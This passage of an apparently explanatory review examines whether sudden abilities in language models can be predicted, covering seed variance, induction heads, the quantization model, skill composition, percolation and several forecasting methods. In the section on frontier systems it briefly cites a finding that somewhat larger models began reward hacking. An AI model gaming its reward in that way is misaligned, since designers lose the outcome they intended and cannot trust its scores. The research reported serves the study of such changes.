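Later experiments recreated the change under simpler conditions. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on a controlled task dropped suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuit formed. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that the time before the circuit forms in a minimal version of the task grows with the square of the length of text the model receives, so doubling the length quadruples the time. An abrupt change can therefore follow a regular law, though finding this one took a detailed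 understanding of the mechanism.

### What repeated training runs reveal

Zhao and colleagues found that copies of a model split into successes and failures near a breakthrough. They also studied how this split develops as models grow. In their addition task, models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers.

The smallest models all failed. Some successful copies appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues consider this the minimum capacity for the skill. The most common result changed from failure to success only at a larger size. A developer who trains one model per size will probably notice the second threshold and miss the first. A model well below the apparent threshold could still acquire the skill by luck, which would matter if the skill were dangerous.

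Larger models can also have more extreme outcomes. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces an ungrammatical question. Most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

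The results on MMLU are less impressive than they first appear, because they mostly reflect whether models learned the answer format. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the retraining data, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the score for guessing. The lower group had not learned to answer with one of the options. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25 per cent or higher.

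A made-up example shows why averages and single runs give such different impressions. Suppose that a copy which learns a skill scores 90 per cent, a copy which doesn't scores zero, and larger models are more likely to learn it:

| Relative model size | Copies that learn the skill | Average score | One possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
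| 8 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, which obscures the fact that each copy either has the skill or lacks it, so no copy scores 27 or 54 per cent. The single runs seem to show a threshold between sizes 2 and 4, but only the odds of having the skill changed. This series of results has about a one in three chance of occurring. There is also a 12 per cent chance that the model of size 2 succeeds and the model of size 4 fails, which would look as if the larger model had lost an ability.

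Averaging hides abrupt changes over time in the same way. If ten copies of a network each learn a skill within 1,000 steps, but at different points in a 100,000-step run, their average score will climb slowly for most of the run.

### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when individual copies of a model learn a skill and what changes inside them at that moment. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. Training lasted 143,000 steps, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for nearly all of it.

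The models had to predict one missing token in each of four tasks. They had to finish copying a string of numbers, complete a word that had appeared earlier (such as "attention" after "atten"), give the next entry in a numbered list, and supply the name Mary at the end of a sentence in which John gives her something. Baherwani and colleagues dated each skill to the first checkpoint at which the right token was the model's top prediction.

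Copies of the same size learned the same skill at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. The paper charts these times but doesn't give a figure for their spread. Larger models learned earlier on average. All ten copies learned the number-copying task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Even small models learned early to complete a repeated word, but most copies about the size of GPT-2 small (an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters) couldn't do the John and Mary task.

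The probability of the right token also jumped from one checkpoint to the next, so the abrupt change was not just a result of the all-or-nothing rule of choosing the top prediction. The change took at most about 1,000 steps, or 0.7 per cent of the run, though it may have been gradual within that interval.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after the leap. They recorded how each attention head in the later checkpoint distributed its attention across the prompt. They then imposed that pattern on the matching head in the earlier checkpoint, leaving its other parameters unchanged. They tested the heads one at a time and selected the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token. Transferring those 16 patterns together recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. In the copying task, for example, heads that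 had spread their attention almost evenly before the leap focused afterward on the previous token or the token to copy.

The earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed to give the right answer, but it lacked the right attention patterns. The evidence for this is much stronger than a match in timing, because the researchers changed the patterns and the skill appeared. But they took the new patterns from a later stage of the same run, so the method could not have revealed the skill beforehand. They also picked the heads by their effect on the same prompt. When they repeated the copying experiment with different prompts, the models learned to answer them at different times, and the sets of important heads overlapped by 23 per cent on average, against 5 per cent expected by chance. The average score on a benchmark of many such questions would rise more smoothly than the score on any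 one of them.

Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to study why these patterns are hard to learn. In one, the model had to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell's next colour depended on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, the loss plateaued for longer and then fell more abruptly, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered the attention heads towards the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. As in Barak and colleagues' task, the hard part was finding the few inputs that mattered, and the change became sharper as the problem grew.

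More attention heads also improved results on these tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so extra heads improve the odds that one finds the right pattern. This would explain why larger models learn earlier and more reliably, but the researchers haven't tested that explanation in large language models.

### How far the results apply to frontier systems

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are far larger than any model in the seed experiments. Baherwani and colleagues tested elementary skills in models of up to 410 million parameters, and they say it is an open question whether the findings hold beyond that. Zhao and colleagues reached 1.5 billion parameters, but only by resetting part of a trained model. No developer could afford to train 80 copies of a frontier model from scratch, so there is no comparable evidence on how much luck affects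 a frontier model's abilities.

In the small experiments, larger models learned easy skills early and with almost every seed, so a frontier model should learn basic copying whatever its seed. Skills at the edge of what a model can learn are more likely to depend on the seed. Grokking is probably a poor guide to pre-training, because it occurs when a network goes over a small set of examples thousands of times, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times. Grokking could be more relevant to later training on small sets of problems.

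More capable systems show some signs of rapid change. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues, in which AlphaZero picked up many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. They also cite work by Pan and colleagues in which models with only 30 per cent more parameters began reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. We can't tell from either finding how often such changes happen in frontier language models.

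A developer could also miss such a change during a large training run. Induction heads affect so many predictions that their formation leaves a visible bump in the overall training loss. Olsson and colleagues point out that an ability such as arithmetic affects far fewer tokens, so its appearance would barely change the overall loss.

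## How can smooth average progress contain sudden new skills?

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns every skill suddenly, as long as it learns many skills at different times. Both sides of the debate could then be partly right, because the average would be predictable even though each skill appeared suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the best-known theory of this kind.

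### Why many small steps make a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues make three assumptions. First, predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and a model has either learned each one or it hasn't. Second, a model learns quanta in order of how often it needs them, starting with the most frequent. Third, the frequency with which it needs the k-th quantum is proportional to k^(−(a+1)), where a is a positive constant. If a is 1, the second quantum is needed a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often.

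In the simplest version, each prediction depends on only one skill, and lacking the needed skill always adds the same amount to the loss. Once a model has learned the first n skills, the loss it can still remove is proportional to the share of predictions that depend on later skills. That share is the sum of the later skills' frequencies. It is close to the area under the curve c × x^(−(a+1)) from x = n onwards, where the constant c makes the frequencies of all skills add up to 1. That area is (c/a) × n^(−a), so the remaining loss falls roughly as n^(−a). This is a power law, like the scaling laws researchers observe.

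For a = 1, c is about 0.61, and adding up the frequencies exactly gives:

| Skills learned | Predictions that need an unlearned skill | Share of the remaining loss that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

Once a model has learned 100 skills, each new one removes only about 1 per cent of the remaining loss, so the loss curve looks smooth. But on the few predictions that need the new skill, the model goes from failure to success in one step.

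Michaud and colleagues relate skills to model size by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times larger learns ten times as many skills. They also assume that a model must see a minimum number of useful examples to learn a skill. Since later skills are rarer, extra data helps less than extra size. With a = 1, a hundred times as much data gives only ten times as many skills.

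Real language models improve much more slowly than in this example. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues estimated that a is about 0.083. At that value, a tenfold increase in size removes only 17 per cent of the remaining loss, and halving the remaining loss takes a model about 4,000 times larger.

The theory also explains why scores jump on only some benchmarks. Scores jump if a task depends on one skill, or on several that the model learns at about the same time. If the model learns the skills at very different times, scores rise gradually.

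### How well the theory has held up

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 versions of the parity puzzle that Barak and colleagues studied. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label for the version, and the network had to discover which three bits mattered in each version. Some versions were much more common than others, following a power law with a = 0.4. Wider networks and networks trained on more data learned more versions, roughly from the most common to the rarest. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the data to fit their assumptions.

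The evidence from real language is weaker. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions draw on several skills. It could also mean that learning is gradual and there are no discrete skills, which they accept may be the simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be due to chance.

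They also tried to measure how often a model uses each skill. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped those for which training would adjust the model's parameters in similar ways. Each group should correspond to one skill. The group sizes followed a rough power law with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The difference is within their margin of error of at least 0.2, but the test is loose because the measured exponent implies that a is 0.24, about three times the expected value. With that value, a tenfold increase in size would remove 42 per cent of the remaining loss instead of 17.

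A smooth scaling law isn't evidence for discrete skills, because other theories also predict one. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. When the overlap is strong, the paper's toy model produces something close to a power law regardless of how often each feature occurs. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the measured exponent for open language models, 0.91, is near the predicted value of 1, but adds that this doesn't identify the mechanism throughout the network. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives power laws from the structure of the data.

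Some researchers already use the quantization model as a working explanation. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more flexible network design should learn more efficiently, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to motivate a single scaling law for model size and data. Both papers build on the theory's assumptions, so neither tests those assumptions independently.

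The assumption that frequency alone determines the order in which a network learns skills has changed the most. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the original theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which a network starts learning some skills only after finishing others. This model seems to fit published scaling laws better.

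Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) add the difficulty of each skill to the theory in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They estimate that the time a network needs to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, where difficulty depends on what the network already knows. Suppose one skill is useful in 1 per cent of cases, with a difficulty of 10, and another is useful in 0.2 per cent of cases, with a difficulty of 1. The rarer skill takes half as long to learn. But if the network first learns something that cuts the common skill's difficulty from 10 to 2, it will learn the common skill faster than the rarer one.

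The researchers also tested this on parity puzzles. With 64 equally difficult puzzles, the network tended to learn the more common ones first (a rank correlation of 0.80), and the average loss took about 23 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical puzzle. Another experiment showed that changing the training data can reverse the order in which skills appear. Each "child" puzzle built on the answer to a "parent" puzzle. The network learned the parents first when child puzzles were 1.1 times as common as their parents, but when they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently by computing their answers directly.

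The best recent evidence from language models is in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026). The researchers inserted new tasks into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, controlling how often each task appeared and how complex it was. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, which supports the idea that models learn common, easy skills first.

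Huang and colleagues also found that larger models retain more of what they learn about rare tasks, besides having room for more skills. In their simplified experiments, small networks learned a little about a rare task each time they saw it, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote the same parameters. Larger networks kept this partial knowledge until they saw the task again, then built on it. A small model may therefore never learn a rare task, even with unlimited data and enough capacity for that task by itself.

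### Tasks that need several skills at once

Many tasks need several skills together, and a model may fail them until it has the last one. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives a simple formula for this. If a model has a probability p of learning each missing skill at every step, the probability that it has all n skills after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. With p = 1 per cent, this gives:

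| Steps | Has one given skill | Has all five | Has all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 60% |

The probability of having a given skill rises fastest at the start, but the probability of having all ten stays near zero for about 100 steps and then climbs steeply. Exact-match scoring can produce a similar curve, but here the model can't do the task until it has every skill. Tests of the separate skills would show progress before then.

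The paper reports a similar pattern in image generators trained on a synthetic task. The formula assumes that models learn the skills independently and never forget them. But Huang and colleagues' results suggest that small models forget rare tasks, which would delay combinations that include them.

Arora and Goyal (2023) take a more general approach in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They treat language as a large collection of short texts, each of which requires a random set of skills to understand. In one example, city councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To understand this, a reader must work out who "they" are, follow the word "because", and know something about councillors and demonstrations.

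Arora and Goyal take scaling laws as given rather than modeling training itself. They assume that a model's mistakes on questions about these texts track the part of its loss that better prediction could remove. They then prove that if scaling halves this removable loss, the model's guaranteed performance on pairs of skills will match its earlier guaranteed performance on single skills. Under the scaling law they use, halving that loss takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, or roughly a hundred times the compute. A second such increase extends the same guarantee to sets of four skills, and a third extends it to sets of eight.

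This explains why models learn combinations of skills late, but it doesn't predict a steep rise. Arora and Goyal call emergence slow, and their result is a lower bound, so a real model could learn combinations sooner.

The theory also implies that models can combine skills that never appeared together in their training text. 10,000 basic skills can form more than 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for all of them to appear in that text. A model that handles even a tenth of these sets must have learned to make new combinations.

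In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether real language models learn simple tasks before the tasks that combine them. They used 53 simple tasks and 38 combined ones, such as turning "write" into "writing" and then into capitals. They followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of training. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one of its parts, and in three cases before both. The tendency is clear, but testing the parts wouldn't always warn that a combined skill was about to appear.

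Models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. They learned copying first, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning late. The orders agreed much less when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed accuracy. They argue that fixed accuracy is the better measure, because a weak model can reach a fraction of its best score while still being bad at the task. All 91 tasks were simple, so difficult abilities may not follow such a stable order.

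A combined task can also improve in stages. In one of Minniti and colleagues' experiments, the loss on a two-skill task fell to a plateau when the network learned the first skill, then fell again when it learned the second. How steep the final rise in performance looks therefore depends on how much the model can do with only some of the skills.

### Thresholds in the structure of the data

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) suggest that some thresholds come from how facts in the training data connect. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, they trained a small language model on an artificial language with 900 things, 18,000 properties and strict rules about which properties each thing could have. A man could walk, for instance, but a telephone couldn't. The things and properties fell into ten separate classes, and only 15 per cent of the valid pairs within a class could appear in the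 training sentences.

The model learned in three phases. It picked up grammar in about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects go together rose suddenly from almost zero to perfect. Soon afterwards, it also improved suddenly at other tasks, such as putting scrambled sentences in order. After about 10,000 steps, it began to infer which descriptions suited which things, including pairs it had never seen. The model could have scored at most 20 per cent on this skill by memorising pairs, but it reached 30 to 35 per cent.

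Percolation theory, which studies how separate points join into large connected groups, may explain the third phase. Here the points are things and properties, and a line joins a thing to a property when the model has learned that they go together. If it has learned that men walk, that lawyers walk and that men can be tall, a chain of lines connects "lawyer" to "tall", so it can infer that lawyers can be tall. With few lines, the points form many small groups and the model can infer little. Past a critical number of lines, one large group forms and the number of possible inferences grows quickly.

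If lines are placed at random between E things and K properties, the critical number of lines is about √(E × K). With 100 things and 100 properties, that is 100 of the 10,000 possible lines. Quadrupling the number of properties to 400 only doubles the critical number, to 200. Lubana and colleagues found that adding properties delayed the transition, and they report that the theory predicts this delay.

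Near this threshold, a single new line can make many pairs available at once. If two groups each contain 50 things and 50 properties, one line between them adds 5,000 pairs. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, a mathematical study of simplified networks, Rydel (2026) similarly concludes that one linking fact can suddenly enable many new inferences.

The percolation model meets one of the requirements from physics because its transition gets sharper as the number of things and properties grows. But the largest connected group grows continuously from the threshold instead of jumping to a large size. The third phase of the experiment also began with a change of slope, and performance then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. The sudden jump at 1,000 steps belongs to a different phase, which the percolation model doesn't cover. The theory also assumes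 that a model can follow chains of any length, while a real model may be able to follow only short ones.

Whether a theory produces a threshold also depends on its definition of emergence. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) points out that there is no phase transition if emergence means mastering gradually larger sets of skills, as it does for Arora and Goyal, but there is one if it means that the learned skills form a large connected group.

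### What it would take to date a named ability

To predict when a model will learn a skill, a forecaster using the quantization model must know the skill's frequency and how many examples it takes to learn. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 useful examples to learn, and one token in a billion provides one. The model should learn it after about 10 trillion tokens. If the true frequency is one in three billion, it will need 30 trillion. Under the corrected theory, the forecaster must also know how difficult the skill is and which other skills make it easier.

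Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could estimate a skill's frequency from the training text. Even with that text, a developer would need to count the passages where the skill improves prediction, which is much harder than counting those that mention it. Michaud and colleagues' method can't provide this count for a future ability, because it finds skills by looking at tokens a model already predicts well. They also considered that it needed too much compute for large models, and used it only on a model with 19 million parameters.

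To predict when a combined ability will appear, a forecaster would need a list of its component skills and some idea of how they depend on each other. Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't use such a list, so it can't predict when a particular ability will appear. It also can't predict how fast loss will fall in a particular field, such as mathematics. Even knowing the simple skills may not be enough. To predict how a model's accuracy on a combined task would change during training, Liu and colleagues used other tasks that the model handled in a similar way internally. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points. Their method also needs examples the model has answered correctly, so it can't be used for an ability that no model has yet.

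Using the percolation model requires knowing which facts are connected and how fast the AI model learns those connections. Lubana and colleagues knew which facts were connected because they had designed the language. None of these studies measured skill frequencies, dependencies or connections for a frontier model. Even if a developer measured them, the results could go out of date when it changed the mix of training data, and they wouldn't cover skills the model gains in later reinforcement learning.

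Lubana and colleagues propose a more practical approach, which is to find what several suddenly improving tasks have in common and test for it directly. In their experiment, the model improved at unscrambling sentences shortly after it learned the rules about which words go together. A developer who knew of such a link from one training run could check when the model learns the same rules in the next run, and expect the dependent tasks to improve soon after.

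## Can smaller models or unfinished training runs foretell a new ability?

A developer who doesn't know which skills make up an ability can still try to predict it by extrapolating from smaller models or from the early part of a training run. Researchers have tested several ways to do this since 2023. They have been able to forecast furthest ahead when small models already have the ability in a weak form. When small models score no better than chance, the earliest forecasts in these tests have come a little over a fourfold increase in compute before the ability appeared.

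### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out that developers could predict how far a larger model's loss would fall, but not which tasks the model could do. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than particular days.

Ganguli and colleagues' examples included three-digit addition and Gopher, a family of models from DeepMind. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, while the model with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. Another example was a family of Google models that write programs. Their success rate rose very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6 to 13 per cent when the number of parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion. Ganguli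 and colleagues took these cases from published results and didn't try to forecast them, so the cases don't show whether a better method would have worked.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave two forecasts based on much smaller models. The first was of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here L is the loss, C is compute, and c is the loss that would remain however large C became. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run, and tested it on internal code that was not in the training data. It reported high accuracy but gave no figure for the error.

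The second forecast was about HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as αC⁻ᵏ, where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. It fitted this curve to models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then extended it to GPT-4. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended. The published chart, for the third-easiest group, shows a close match. OpenAI said its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

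A thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but the method works only if every small model can solve every included problem at least once, given enough attempts. So OpenAI was predicting how much a weak ability would improve, rather than whether a new one would appear. It also predicted an average of logarithms, from which we can't work out how many problems a model will solve. For example, two problems with pass rates of 90 and 10 per cent have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 30 per cent, but the average pass rates are 50 and 30 per cent respectively. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data.

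OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge from the odds whether someone was right to take a bet, when the outcome suggests the wrong answer. The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and OpenAI's earlier models had got worse with size. GPT-4 did better, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

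### Measuring success rates close to zero

If a model solves a problem once in 20,000 attempts, it will almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such success rates by having the model try again until it had produced one or two correct answers, or had made about 100,000 attempts. They then divided the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. Because this measures complete, correct answers, the forecaster doesn't have to convert the result from a smoother metric.

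Hu and colleagues used the scaling law for loss to derive how the success rate should rise with model size. If the loss on every token of the answer falls at the same rate as the model gets larger, the success rate should be about exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. For example, if making a model ten times larger changes the exponent from −8 to −4, the success rate rises from 0.03 to 1.8 per cent. Another tenfold increase changes the exponent to −2 and raises the success rate to 14 per cent. An ordinary test might detect only this last rise, but the first two success rates are enough to predict the third.

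To test the method, the researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used models of up to 1.5 billion to predict the largest model's results. Their abstract highlights an error of 0.05 per cent, which comes from one HumanEval result where they predicted a pass rate of 5.987 per cent and measured 5.990. This was the most accurate of four predictions made by fitting a separate curve to each question. The other three were off by 1.7, 2.9 and 19 per cent of the measured rate. Fitting one curve to the whole test gave errors of 9 to 21 per cent, but it was more accurate on one task, naming a film from a string of emoji, so a forecaster couldn't have been sure beforehand which fit to trust.

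The prediction also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Since Hu and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size, it took about 2.6 times as much compute to train.

Some abilities didn't follow the expected curve. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, performance improved faster and faster compared with the curve. On the other three, some of the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, leaving too few data points to judge.

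Hu and colleagues proved that a need for several steps of reasoning can't explain this acceleration if each step follows the expected curve, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits performance on the whole task. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a fast-improving one can overtake the others. In a made-up example, one mechanism has success rates of 0.03, 0.6 and 4 per cent at relative sizes 1, 10 and 100, while another has rates of almost zero, 0.2 and 37 per cent. A forecaster who sees only the two smaller models would follow the first mechanism and predict 4 per cent for the largest. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because they only showed that a curve with two mechanisms fits the results better. But if it is right, a forecast based on a good fit could badly underestimate the next model.

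The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right and the resulting noise hides small improvements.

### Fitting one law to many developers' models

A single developer usually trains only a few sizes of a model, too few to show the shape of a steep curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used public models from many developers. Compute alone predicts ability poorly across developers, because some get much more ability from the same amount. So Ruan and colleagues first compared 77 models from 21 families by their scores on standard benchmarks.

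Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, which resembles general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97 per cent. Within each family, the general-ability score rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve linking these combined scores to performance on a harder task.

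For the main test, the researchers fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then compared the predictions with the results of 30 stronger models. The test included four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities, which were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and two arithmetic tasks. The curves were smooth and predicted roughly where the stronger models would start to succeed, with much smaller errors than curves based on compute. On the arithmetic tasks, so many of the weaker models scored close to perfect that the researchers lowered the compute cut-off to a quarter of its original value. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents, using only models that scored well below it.

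Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions remained accurate on the four emergent tasks. Accurate predictions for new models are better evidence than a good fit to old data. But the formulas use a model's scores on standard benchmarks, so they only work for models that already exist. For a planned model, the developer would first have to predict those scores from compute, which adds another source of error.

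The method is more useful for judging a new model on a test that is expensive to run, such as a long agent task. Ruan and colleagues didn't account for the possibility that a developer's training data contained the benchmark questions, which could make the results misleading. The method also needs some models that score slightly above chance on the target task. Berti and colleagues describe a related approach by Zhang and colleagues, who look for simpler tasks on which small models' results correlate with the later ability.

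### Fine-tuning as an early test

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case, in which every available model still scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models succeed at it, and that with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models succeed.

They used this to predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning, given only a few examples in its prompt. First they fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of data. Then they fitted the formula E = k(log D)^α + C, where E is the pre-training loss at which the score starts to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Finally, they extended the curve down to the handful of examples that a prompt contains. They found the actual threshold using larger models, with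 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold on all four benchmarks. Snell and colleagues then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it worked even when reaching the threshold took 4.3 times as much compute as the latest remaining checkpoint had used. The multiple was 3.9 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, 2.3 on a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 on a test of common sense. If the compute used to train the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, a multiple of 4.3 gives about 11 months of warning and 1.9 gives about five. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, which they attributed to noise.

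An error of 0.1 matters because loss falls slowly with scale. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues estimated that lowering Llama 2's loss by 0.15 would require increasing its size from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in model size. Most of the predictions were closer than that, but a forecast could count as a success here and still be badly wrong about the size at which an ability appears.

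On APPS, a difficult programming test, the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16 per cent of problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because no larger model trained on the same data existed. The four forecasts they could check were about existing models, so nobody had to commit to a forecast before the result was available.

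Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that further pre-training would have brought anyway, or it may reveal an ability that the model already has. They also expect the method to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, because fine-tuning on a narrow task might improve one skill and leave the others too weak.

### Forecasting a single training run

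The methods so far predict how a typical model of a given size will behave. Howe instead tried to predict when each of his 30 small transformers would learn to continue a repeated sequence. He used the formation of the attention head that tracks the previous token as an early sign, because an induction head can't work without it.

Models whose alarms came earlier also tended to learn the skill earlier (rank correlation 0.977), and the median alarm came 975 steps before the model learned the skill. All the models learned it between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the middle of that range would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe did better with a 300-step forecast window, which contained the right moment in all 15 runs he held back for testing.

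He then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. It was right in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms in runs where he had made the skill impossible to learn, for example by removing all repetition from the training text.

Howe also designed a test to break the rule. He built a language in which the previous token was useful for other reasons, so the early head formed even in models that could not learn the skill. The rule gave a false alarm in all 10 of those runs. A revised rule also requires the model's copying to improve slightly at the same time. It gave no false alarms, and in 10 runs that did learn the skill, its median warning was 1,900 steps.

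The fixed gap of 975 steps also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved either the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, or the amount of text per step, the gap became about 2.3 times longer. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84 per cent of the time the model needed to learn the skill. He therefore made the forecast proportional to the time of the alarm. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the skill should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule was right in all five runs of a further test.

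Howe's checks for false alarms are the strongest part of the work. In separate experiments on grokking, one warning signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice but failed when he tested it on new runs. This single-author preprint covers only small models and one ability. Howe registered the forecasts in his own public code repository, not with a third party. He accepts that most of the abilities developers worry about have no known precursor, and that a frontier developer has only one run of each model and no matching runs in which the ability cannot form.

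### How far ahead the forecasts reached

| Method | What the researchers forecast | Reach | Error | Fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curve (OpenAI) | GPT-4's final loss | At least 10,000 times the compute | "High accuracy", no figure | Yes, shortly after training began |
| Pass-rate curve (OpenAI) | Average log pass rate on most HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 times the compute | Close in most groups, too high on the easiest; no figure | Yes, before training ended |
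| Repeated sampling (Hu and colleagues) | Success rates of a model with 2.4 billion parameters | About 2.6 times the compute | 0.05 to 19% with a curve per question, 9 to 21% with one curve | Before training, by their account; no registration described |
| Law across public models (Ruan and colleagues) | Scores on emergent tasks and agent tests | From weaker to stronger models, no single multiple | Shown in charts | Formulas yes, for 20 later models; their benchmark scores came afterwards |
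| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Loss at which scores leave chance | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Within 0.1 in loss | No, the models already existed |
| Precursor inside the network (Howe) | Step at which a small model learns to continue sequences | 975 steps, about 15% of the run | 300-step window, right in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 new runs | Yes, for the new runs |

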